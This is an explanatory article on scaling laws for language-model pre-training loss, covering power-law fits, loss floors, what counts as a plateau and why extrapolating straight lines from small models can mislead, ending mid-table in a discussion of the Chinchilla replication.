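# Plateaus in scaling laws for pre-training loss, and what they mean for extrapolation

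## What is a scaling law for pre-training loss, and what counts as a plateau?

A scaling law for pre-training loss is an empirical formula that relates a language model's loss, or prediction error, to the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computation used to train it. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Researchers fit a scaling law to a family of small models, then use it to estimate the loss of a much larger one before training it. The usual formula is a power law, which looks like a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Sometimes measured losses fall more slowly than the line, and people call this a plateau, though they use the word for several different situations.

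### How loss measures prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The pre-training loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, usually over text held out of the training set. Its unit is the nat per token, where a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit.

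Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

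The three values add up to 8.52, so the loss on this sentence is 2.84 nats per token. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04, with the other two probabilities unchanged, would have a loss of 2.61. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8.

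Pre-training loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.84 nats gives a perplexity of about 17. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it faced 17 equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats a predictor as equivalent to a compressor, since an ideal code can store each token in a number of bits equal to its negative log probability (in base 2). A loss of 2.84 nats is about 4.1 bits per token, and a model with a lower loss would compress the same text into a smaller file.

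The average loss per token can differ between two models just because they use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose a different tokenizer splits "chocolate" in two, and the model still gives the whole word a probability of 0.02. The total loss is still 8.52, but it is now averaged over four tokens, so the average falls to 2.13 even though the prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises this problem about comparing OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic, which use many more tokens per word. The choice of test text matters too, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. A well-run scaling study avoids both problems by using the same tokenizer and test text for every model.

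### Parameters, data and compute

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

Training compute C is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N, so the total is 6N per token and 6ND for the run. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, therefore took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

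Kaplan and colleagues exclude the embedding parameters from N because the trends were much cleaner without them. These parameters turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. D can mean the size of the data set or the number of tokens the model processes, which differ when training repeats text. Here D is the number of tokens processed, and each token is new unless otherwise noted.

Because C fixes the product of N and D, training a larger model on the same compute budget means using less text. A large model trained on little text and a small model trained on a lot of text can use the same compute and reach quite different losses. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss for that budget.

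### Why a power law is a straight line

A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For loss and model size it has the form

L = k / N^α

where k is a constant and α is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log k − α log N

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α, provided that the axes show log N and log L. The exponent sets how steeply the line falls.

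Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.076 for model size, N. Doubling N therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Their fitted formula gives a loss of 4.02 nats for a model with one million parameters, 3.37 for ten million, 2.83 for a hundred million and 2.38 for a billion. Each tenfold increase in N lowers the loss by about 16 percent, but the reduction in nats shrinks from 0.65 to 0.54 to 0.45. Halving the loss would require multiplying N by roughly 9,000.

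Diminishing returns are part of the law. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that doubling model or data size lowers the loss by only a few percent. Any falling power law appears to level off on ordinary axes, so someone reading such a graph may think progress is ending even when every model is exactly on trend. The kind of plateau that matters for forecasting is a departure from the trend, and logarithmic axes are needed to see it.

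### From guessing to the floor

Power laws of this kind became a standard tool in deep learning after Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published a large study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They cut training sets into portions that roughly doubled in size, over two to three orders of magnitude, and searched for the model that did best on each portion. They did this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition.

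For models that predicted the next word, the loss fell as a power of data size with an exponent of about 0.066. The exponent was nearly the same for recurrent networks of two and four layers and for a third design with a markedly different structure. The four-layer network was about 1.5 percent less accurate than the two-layer one throughout, so the change of design shifted the loss curve up or down without changing its exponent.

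From these results Hestness and colleagues drew a sketch of a complete learning curve, with three regions:

- In the small-data region the model has too little to learn from and does no better than guessing. Their image classifiers had to choose among 1,000 classes, and with fewer than about 25 training images per class their loss stayed near ln 1,000, or 6.9, which is what blind guessing gives.
- In the power-law region every additional example helps, and the curve is straight on log-log axes.
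- In the irreducible-error region the curve flattens out towards a lower bound that no amount of further data can remove.

Part of that lower bound comes from the task itself. Many words can follow "I really like", and even a perfect predictor could not know which one a particular writer chose. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), which extends the Baidu work, attributes the last region to this randomness in the data. Hestness and colleagues add other causes, such as wrong labels. They reached the bound only on toy problems, so the flat right-hand end of their sketch was an expectation for real applications.

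There is no agreed theory of the middle region either. Earlier mathematical work mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, several times larger than those Hestness and colleagues measured on real tasks. Eight years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power-law fall in cross-entropy as unclear. Without an accepted theory that determines where the straight part ends, the case for extending a line beyond the data rests mainly on how well past extrapolations have predicted loss.

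### The two classic formulas

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, carried the method over to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their data sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They gave a separate power law for each quantity:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

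N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants that depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. Each law comes with a condition, which is that the other quantities must not be the bottleneck. The law for N assumes ample data, the law for D assumes a large enough model, and the law for C assumes that the budget goes to a model of the best size. For the case where N and D both matter, they proposed a joint formula:

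L(N,D) = [(N_c / N)^(0.076/0.095) + D_c / D]^0.095

If N grows without limit while D stays the same, the first term in the brackets goes to zero and the loss approaches (D_c / D)^0.095. A curve of loss against model size would then flatten, although more data would lower the loss again.

As N and D both grow without limit, the loss predicted by the formula approaches zero, which would require text to be perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trends at the upper end of their range, but wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss".

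Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the flattening into the formula. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their conclusions. Its three terms stand for three sources of error:

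- E is the floor, or irreducible loss. It is the loss of an ideal predictor and should equal the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that remains when one knows everything about how people write.
- A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model. Even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor, by an amount that shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since the model takes a limited number of learning steps on a limited sample of text.

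The last two terms make up the excess loss, the part that scale can still remove. E, A, B, α and β are all estimated by fitting. Nobody measures the floor, E, directly, and estimates of it depend on the data and the fitting method. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit from partly reconstructed data, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

The exponents in the two formulas measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Kaplan's 0.076 describes how fast the whole loss falls, while Chinchilla's α describes how fast one part of the loss above the floor falls. The second formula will therefore give a larger exponent than the first even when both are fitted to the same measurements.

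The two groups disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow about equally, each roughly as the square root of C. The results differ largely because the two groups counted parameters and ran their training differently. Along the compute-optimal path of the Chinchilla formula, both penalty terms shrink at the same rate, so the excess loss above E is a power law in C. On log-log axes, the excess loss is a straight line, while the total loss curves gradually towards E.

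### Local slope, plateau and break

To say precisely that a curve flattens, one needs its steepness at a particular size. The local slope is that steepness on log-log axes, given here as a positive number. For two models of neighbouring sizes it is approximately

slope ≈ ln(L₁/L₂) / ln(N₂/N₁)

If a doubling of N brings the loss from 3.00 to 2.85, the local slope is 0.074. A pure power law has the same local slope everywhere. In the Chinchilla formula, with so much data that the D term is negligible, the local slope is

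α × (L − E) / L

or the exponent times the share of the loss that is still above the floor. With an α of 0.3, chosen for illustration, the slope is 0.15 when half of the loss is excess and 0.03 when only a tenth is.

A plateau is a range of sizes over which loss falls less than the trend fitted outside that range predicts, where the shortfall exceeds the ordinary scatter between training runs. For example, if a family of small models follows Kaplan's line and has a loss of 2.83 at 100 million parameters, the line predicts 2.42 at 800 million. If the measured loss there is 2.75, the local slope is about 0.014 instead of 0.076, and the range counts as a plateau. The comparison also assumes a constant recipe, meaning that everything about the runs except their scale stays the same, including the data mix, the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the learning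 rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are.

Whether losses count as a plateau depends on which trend you fit. Suppose the losses follow the Chinchilla formula exactly, including its floor. The large models will be on trend if you compare them with that formula, but they will seem to have reached a plateau if you compare them with a straight line through the small models. Both comparisons are accurate, but the two trends lead to different forecasts.

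A break is a scale at which the local slope changes to a new value, making the curve either flatter or steeper. The slow bend towards a floor contains no break, because the curve flattens gradually without settling at a new slope along the way. A plateau that begins and ends within the measured range has a break at each end.

All of this concerns the final losses of separate models of different sizes. Engineers also use "plateau" for a period when a single model's loss stays flat during training, but that plateau appears on a different curve, which plots loss against training steps.

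### Five things that people call a plateau

| What people call a plateau | What is going on | What it implies for a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to a floor | Little excess loss remains | More scale will lower the loss very little |
| Shortage of another resource | N grows while D stays put, or the reverse | Loss will fall again when the scarce resource grows |
| Fault of counting or training | Someone miscounted N or C, or tuned some of the runs badly | The trend must be fitted again after correction |
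| Stall followed by a renewed fall | The local slope drops, then recovers, under one recipe | A line fitted to the stall will predict too high a loss |
| Run of released models that barely improve | Successive products differ in size, data and recipe | None, until one knows how much scale went into each |

The Baidu experiments contain examples of two of these. In speech recognition, a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, because they had run short of parameters. A model with 87 million stayed close to the trend for longer. In the language experiments, the larger runs drifted above the line because their settings no longer suited them, and larger batches (the amount of text in each learning step) with higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. The two cases can look alike on a graph. The analyst's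 choices matter even when the runs are sound. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law studies, that the equation, the training setup and the optimization method can each change the fitted law and so the conclusions.

A run of disappointing releases differs from the other four because it is plotted against date. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models (models as they stand after pre-training), measured on held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Raschka remarks that he would still like to see the graph plotted against training compute. Without that information, the slow years look like a plateau that could come either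 from large increases in compute that barely lowered the loss or from a period in which OpenAI hardly increased its pre-training compute.

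## How can a straight line through a few model sizes mislead?

Forecasts of pre-training loss usually start from a few small models, because these take little compute to train. If a model ten or a hundred times larger then has a higher loss than a straight line through the small models' losses predicts, people may call the result a plateau when the line itself could be wrong. The true curve may look straight only over the fitted range, random variation between runs may have tilted the line, or the line may depend heavily on which runs the analyst kept.

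### Why raw loss flattens without a break

With as much data as the model can use, the Chinchilla formula reduces to L = E + A/N^α. Write x for ln N, so that A/N^α becomes A e^(−αx). Differentiating gives

dL/dx = −αA e^(−αx) = −α(L − E)

because A e^(−αx) is the excess loss, L − E. A log-log graph shows ln L on the vertical axis, and the derivative of ln L is the derivative of L divided by L:

d(ln L)/dx = −α(L − E)/L

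This is the local slope given earlier, without the minus sign. If the formula holds, a graph of raw loss must flatten, because the excess share of the loss, (L − E)/L, shrinks as N grows.

Subtracting the floor first would straighten the graph, but that requires an estimate of E, and a few small models give a poor one.

### A worked example with three sizes

*Chinchilla Scaling*, the 2024 replication of the Chinchilla fit, estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01 and α = 0.3478. Suppose these constants describe a family of models perfectly, data is unlimited and the measurements are noise-free. An analyst unaware of the loss floor E trains models with 100 million, 316 million and 1 billion parameters, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, and uses least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithm of loss against the logarithm of model size.

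| Parameters | Loss on the true curve | Loss on the fitted line | Local slope of the true curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million (fitted) | 2.61 | 2.60 | 0.106 |
| 316 million (fitted) | 2.35 | 2.37 | 0.079 |
| 1 billion (fitted) | 2.17 | 2.16 | 0.057 |
| 10 billion (forecast) | 1.98 | 1.80 | 0.028 |
| 100 billion (forecast) | 1.89 | 1.50 | 0.013 |

The line is within 1 percent of each of the three measured losses. Its R², the share of the variation in log loss that the line accounts for, is 0.992. This is weak evidence that the underlying curve is straight, because almost any smoothly falling curve is close to a line over a tenfold range. The fitted exponent of 0.080 is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues reported for raw loss, but the excess loss in this example falls with an exponent of 0.348.

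At 10 billion parameters the line predicts a loss of 1.80, which is below the floor and so impossible under the formula that generated the data. The line crosses the floor at about 9 billion parameters. If an analyst then trained the 10-billion-parameter model, its loss would be 0.20 nats lower than the 1-billion model's, instead of the predicted 0.37. The analyst might well report a plateau, even though the larger model follows the same law as the smaller ones.

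The error is even larger if the analyst uses the line to estimate the model size needed to reach a given loss. For a loss of 1.90, the line gives about 5 billion parameters and the true curve about 67 billion.

The three fitted points hint at the problem. The two outer losses lie above the line and the middle one lies below it, as they would if the underlying curve bent upward. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) recommends checking the residuals, the gaps between the measurements and the fit, for such trends before using a fit to plan a larger run. Here the largest residual is only 0.9 percent of the loss, so ordinary scatter between runs could easily hide this pattern.

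### Noise between neighbouring sizes

Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5 percent at Kaplan's exponent, while the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and often the order of its data, can change the final loss by up to 4 percent. If one model's loss is 2 percent below the trend and the loss of a model twice its size is 2 percent above, the measured loss falls by only 1.3 percent between them, and the local slope is 0.018 instead of 0.076. The two runs would look like the start of a plateau even though they deviate from the trend only by chance.

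Even much smaller scatter matters when the sizes are close together. If each loss has a standard deviation of 1 percent, the slope between two models a factor of two apart has a standard deviation of about 0.020, more than a quarter of Kaplan's exponent. For two models a factor of ten apart, it is about 0.006. The noise in each run is the same in both cases, but the real fall in loss is much larger over the wider gap, so the noise distorts the slope less.

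### How one error spreads to the forecast

The effect of a single bad measurement on a straight-line forecast has an exact formula, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, take from the textbook theory of linear regression. Let there be K model sizes, let u_j be the logarithm of the j-th size and let y_j be the logarithm of its loss. The forecast at a larger size u* is a weighted sum of the measured values y_j, and the weight on measurement j is

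h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

where ū is the average of the u_j, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The first term reflects the fact that an error at any size lifts or lowers the whole line a little. The second describes how the error tilts the line. The tilt grows with the distance of the bad measurement from the centre of the fitted sizes, and its effect grows with the distance of the forecast from the same centre.

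For sizes that are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, the spacing cancels. If the forecast lies i steps beyond size j, and c = (K + 1)/2 is the middle position, the weight becomes

h_j = 1/K + 12(j − c)(j + i − c) / [K(K² − 1)]

For example, a line could be fitted to five models, each twice the size of the one before, from 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and used to forecast the loss at 25.6 billion, four doublings past the largest. Then K = 5, c = 3, j = 5 and i = 4, and the weight on the largest model is 1/5 + 12 × 2 × 6/120 = 1.4. A loss that is 1 percent too high at 1.6 billion parameters raises the forecast by 1.4 percent.

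From the smallest model to the largest, the five weights are −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. The negative weights mean that an unusually bad small model steepens the line and makes the forecast too optimistic. If the smallest model's loss is 1 percent too high and the largest model's is 1 percent too low, both errors lower the forecast, by 2.4 percent in total. This is a realistic worry because small models are harder to tune well than large ones. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 percent at every size, the forecast has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percent. Two standard deviations are nearly as large as the gain from doubling model size.

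Wider spacing helps. If each of the five sizes is four times the one before, a forecast sixteen times beyond the largest model is only two steps away. The weight on the largest model then falls to 1.0, and the forecast's standard deviation to about 1.3 percent.

The formula accounts only for how measurement errors affect a forecast from a fitted line, and it assumes that the true relation is straight. In the three-size example, the measurements were perfect and the forecast for 10 billion parameters was still 9 percent too low. Training extra models of the same sizes would not have reduced that error, because it only averages away noise.

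### What it takes to estimate the floor

The natural remedy is to fit a floor along with the exponent. On perfect data, three evenly spaced losses are enough to recover all three constants. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses a version of the following calculation to start its fits.

Subtracting each loss from the one before removes E, because E is the same in both. In the worked example, the loss falls by 0.262 over the first step and 0.176 over the second. The ratio of the second fall to the first, 0.670, is the factor by which the excess loss shrinks in one step. We can use it to solve for α, then A, then E. With these values, the forecast for 10 billion parameters is exactly right.

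The calculation relies on the difference between two differences, though, so small errors change the result a lot. The table below shows the calculation repeated for three ranges of model size, each with a 1 percent error in only the largest model's loss. The true floor is 1.82 in every case.

| Sizes fitted | Estimated floor if the largest loss is 1% too low | Estimated floor if it is 1% too high |
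|---|---|---|
| 100M, 200M, 400M | 0.45 | 2.13 |
| 100M, 316M, 1B | 1.55 | 1.98 |
| 100M, 1B, 10B | 1.75 | 1.88 |

The loss floor is practically unknown when the model sizes span only a fourfold range, and even over a tenfold range the estimates differ enough to support opposite conclusions about whether further scaling would help much. If the floor were 1.98, a 1-billion-parameter model with a loss of 2.17 would already have achieved most of the possible improvement, but if it were 1.55, the loss could still fall a lot.

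For the tenfold range, the same measurement errors give curve forecasts from 1.89 to 2.05 at 10 billion parameters, where the true value is 1.98. The straight-line forecasts vary less, from 1.77 to 1.83, but all of them are too low. Close agreement between repeated straight-line fits is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is right.

Lourie and colleagues saw this instability in real training runs. They drew several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, from about 4 million to 34 million parameters, and fitted a law with a floor to each sample. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but diverged at larger scales, because the estimated floors varied widely from sample to sample. They point out that comparing two fitted laws at large enough scales amounts to comparing their estimated floors, which become reliable only once the loss has started to level off.

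Their comparison of two transformer designs shows how the predicted winner at large scale can depend on an assumption about the floor. Transformers contain normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network at a steady size. Designers can put these layers before each processing block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Lourie and colleagues trained both designs at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, and pre-norm did better over that range. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the extrapolated curves crossed and post-norm came out ahead at scales beyond any they had tested. When they fitted the same measurements with one floor for both designs, pre-norm stayed ahead. They preferred pre-norm, partly because it did better at the sizes they had measured.

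### A test with and without a floor

Zhao and Ren compared the two kinds of fit on Pythia, a family of eight open models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted each formula to the five smallest models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the losses of the three largest, at 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. Pythia comes in two versions, one trained on a large text collection called the Pile and one on the same collection with duplicate documents removed.

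They measured loss on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model must predict the last word of a passage, which is a narrower measure than loss on general held-out text. The fitted floor is specific to that benchmark and can't be used to estimate the entropy of language as a whole. The comparison between formulas is still informative because all of them were applied to the same task.

| Formula | Average error on the five fitted models | Average held-out error, standard Pile | Average held-out error, deduplicated Pile |
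|---|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 4.7% | 22.0% | 22.1% |
| Power law with a floor | 2.7% | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| Expansion with five terms | 2.1% | 33.4% | 23.3% |

The straight-line forecast, which has no floor, was 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model, an error in the direction the derivation predicts. Adding a floor removed most of the error on the standard version and about half on the other. Anyone who trusted the straight line would have thought the largest Pythia models fell well short, although a single smooth curve through the small models predicted their loss much better.

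These results cover one family of models on one benchmark, with five fitted sizes. An error of 6 to 10 percent is also still large, since at Kaplan's exponent, doubling a model's size lowers the loss by slightly less than 6 percent. The evidence for including a floor is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value of it.

### Why adding more terms does not help

The formula in the last row of that table has the lowest error on the fitted models and the highest on the larger ones. Zhao and Ren had a theoretical reason to try it. In their mathematical model of learning, the excess loss is approximately a sum of three power laws with different exponents, and one of the three terms can be negative. The local slope of the excess loss can therefore rise and fall with size before it settles at a final value, so even a graph with the correct floor subtracted may bend. A formula with more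 terms should in principle describe that bend better.

On a narrow range of sizes, however, power laws with similar exponents have almost the same shape. Over a tenfold range, a single power law with an exponent of about 0.347 matches an equal mixture of N^−0.3 and N^−0.4 to within 0.2 percent. No realistic measurement could show whether the single law or the mixture produced the data. A fitting program with both terms can give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one, so that they nearly cancel over the fitted range while following the noise in the data. Outside that range they no longer cancel, and the forecast can be far too high or too low.

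Mathematicians measure this weakness with the condition number, an upper limit on how much a small relative error in the data can grow in the fitted constants. For the five Pythia sizes, Zhao and Ren calculated a condition number of about 2 for the power law without a floor, 32 for the one with a floor and almost 98,000 for the five-term expansion. They also considered a floor plus three completely free power laws, but five model sizes cannot determine its seven constants. When the curve is close to a single power law, adding more sizes doesn't remove the problem.

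Adding more models within the same size range does little to fix this. Zhao and Ren prove that for a floor and three terms with fixed gaps between their exponents, the condition number grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the range's width on a logarithmic axis, once that range is narrow. Halving the width quadruples their lower bound. They advise increasing the ratio between the largest and smallest test model sizes, and Lourie and colleagues likewise expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many close together.

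### Which runs go into the fit

Analysts also decide which runs to include in a fit. Lourie and colleagues, for example, left out the two shortest training lengths at every model size, because short runs fitted the law poorly and leaving them out improved predictions for their larger validation models. The decision is reasonable, and other groups have done the same, but it means Lourie and colleagues chose where the fitted range starts partly by how well the law worked there.

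The *(Mis)Fitting* survey by Li and colleagues examined such choices across the literature. According to Lourie and colleagues, it found many published scaling laws hard to reproduce and judged laws fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer to be unreliable. Lourie and colleagues dispute part of the second conclusion. After very thorough tuning, they found clear scaling laws in models as small as 4 million parameters, and laws fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters closely predicted the loss at 268 million. They agree that longer extrapolations from such small models are unsafe.

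The Chinchilla runs show how much a modest change in the selection of runs can matter. Zhao and Ren used 245 of them, which the 2024 replication recovered from a published graph. They treated the 221 runs with up to 4 billion parameters as the small-scale experiments and held back the 24 larger ones. From each fit they calculated the exponent that sets how fast the compute-optimal model size grows with compute.

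| Runs used | Formula | Exponent of model size against compute |
|---|---|---|
| All 221 small runs | Power laws in N and D | 0.67 |
| 205 small runs with loss up to 3.15 | Power laws in N and D | 0.56 |
| 205 small runs with loss up to 3.15 | Quadratic in the logarithms of N and D | 0.53 |
| 228 runs of all sizes with loss up to 3.15 | Full-sample reference fit | 0.48 |

Dropping 16 of the 221 runs moved the exponent from 0.67, not far from the 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues, most of the way to the 0.5 of Hoffmann and colleagues. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the fit to all 221 runs implies a model about 103 times larger, while the fit without those 16 implies one about 47 times larger. The narrow 90 percent interval around the first estimate, 0.664 to 0.678, reflects the imprecision of reading points off a graph. An interval of that kind cannot show that a slightly different choice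 of runs would give a very different answer.

Zhao and Ren dropped the 16 runs because high losses probably came from short training, though the recovered data does not include the learning-rate schedules that could confirm this. On the 23 held-out runs that also had a loss of 3.15 or less, dropping them reduced the average error from 1.92 to 1.34 percent with the power-law formula, and to 0.79 percent with the quadratic one. The quadratic formula has no floor. It did well because 205 runs, spread over many values of both N and D, were enough to determine its six coefficients, whereas Pythia had only five sizes. It would still predict the loss of much larger models poorly, because a quadratic that bends upwards eventually reaches a minimum, after which it predicts that loss rises with size.

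The remaining held-out run had a loss above 3.15. Including it raised the average error of the trimmed power-law fit from 1.34 to 2.34 percent, which implies that the fit was off by about 25 percent on this one run. The fit to all 221 small runs, which was worse on the other 23, was off by about 3 percent on this run.

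## Does loss level off towards a floor at large sizes?

Loss has to level off eventually because text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss. A pure power law, however, falls towards zero. The compute law of Kaplan and colleagues gives a loss of 1.67 nats at 10^24 FLOP, 1.05 at 10^28 and 0.66 at 10^32. At some point along this curve, the predicted loss becomes lower than any model could achieve. That point depends on how unpredictable text is, and estimates of this still differ.

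If a news story reports the result of a fair coin toss, for example, no model of any size can have an average loss below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that word. In general,

loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where P is the true distribution of the next token and Q is the model's prediction. H(P) is the entropy of P. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra loss from predicting Q when the truth is P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

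*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that even an omniscient predictor has a loss of H(P), the entropy of the text's distribution. More parameters and data reduce only the divergence between the model and that distribution, according to the theory in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026). *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives that the loss approaches the entropy from above if training succeeds. These arguments show that the loss on a given source of text has a floor, but they don't give its value.

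### Where the early laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own laws could not all hold at very large scale. They advised spending most new compute on larger models, so the amount of training text would grow only as C^0.26, where C is compute. Under their law for data, the loss can then fall no faster than about C^−0.03, but their law for compute has it falling as C^−0.050. At large enough C, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text.

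They put the crossing at roughly 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, with compute of about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day.) They warned that these figures could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction, because when two lines have similar slopes, a small change in either slope moves their crossing a lot. The rounded constants in their appendix reproduce that compute and loss, but using the slightly different formula for data growth from their main text moves the crossing to about 10^5 petaflop/s-days and 1.5 nats per token.

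The cautious reading is that at least one law fails at or before the crossing. Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured, more boldly, that transformers would have extracted all the reliable information in text by that point. If so, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of text's entropy per token.

The conjecture depends heavily on data growing slowly with compute. If D grows as the square root of C, as Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended, the data law allows the loss to fall as C^−0.048. That is nearly the same rate as in the compute law, so the two curves would cross only far beyond any realistic budget. The figure of 1.7 nats is very close to the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, but this is probably a coincidence, especially since the two groups used different text and tokenizers.

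### Adding a constant to the law

Later in 2020 an overlapping team at OpenAI added a floor to the formula. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict images, video and mathematics problems one token at a time, and fitted

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

where x is model size or compute and L∞ is the floor. They interpreted L∞ as the entropy of the data and the other term as the divergence between the data and the model. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could represent the true distribution exactly.

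| Data | Floor fitted against model size | Floor fitted against compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 3.13 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 2.21 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Language | none | none |

The floor is well measured for the smallest images. At a billion parameters, the fitted excess loss is only 0.02 nats per token out of 3.14, or about 4 nats for a whole image of 192 tokens. Because some measurements are this close to the floor, the two estimates of it agree to within 0.01. For mathematics, one estimate is twice the other. Henighan and colleagues suspected that weight decay, a training setting that usually hurts early in training and helps later, had distorted the compute trend.

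For language, they kept a pure power law, based on results from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. They wrote that even those results did not yet allow "a meaningful estimate for the entropy of natural language".

They also tested whether a model whose loss is near the floor has anything useful left to learn, by taking image models of increasing size and training each one further to label photographs. The classification loss kept falling as a power law in model size, even at sizes where the loss on the original task had almost stopped improving. A small remaining excess above the floor can therefore still matter a lot for what a model can do.

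### The bend in Chinchilla's frontier

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the floor for language, and they also reported a bend in their measurements that does not depend on the formula. The measurements came from models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each trained with four learning-rate schedules of different lengths. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they took the lowest loss that any run had reached. These points form the compute-loss frontier.

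In an appendix, they fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last third of the frontier points. The lines differed, so a projection from very small models disagrees with one from larger models. They gave no slopes for the lines and no revised forecast of the loss, but the curvature suggested to them that "even smaller models may be optimal for large FLOP budgets". They left the curvature out of their main analysis and deferred it to future work.

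A floor would bend the loss frontier in this way. As with model size, the local slope of the raw loss along the compute-optimal path is the exponent of the excess loss times the share of the loss above the floor. With the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*, this slope falls from 0.068 at 10^19 FLOP to 0.051 at 10^20, 0.038 at 10^21 and 0.027 at 10^22. The single exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues reported lies inside this range, as expected if they measured a short piece of a curve.

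However, a floor can't explain a bend in the best model size. E is the same for every split between N and D, so it doesn't affect which split is best, and the Chinchilla formula makes the best N an exact power law in compute. For the compute budget they later used for Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues got about 40 billion parameters from the fitted formula and 67 billion from the frontier. They attributed the gap partly to curvature, but the replication found a more ordinary cause.

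### Two fits to the same experiments

For *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 245 runs from a published graph. They dropped five that had unusually high losses and very little data per parameter, then repeated the original fitting procedure on the other 240.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
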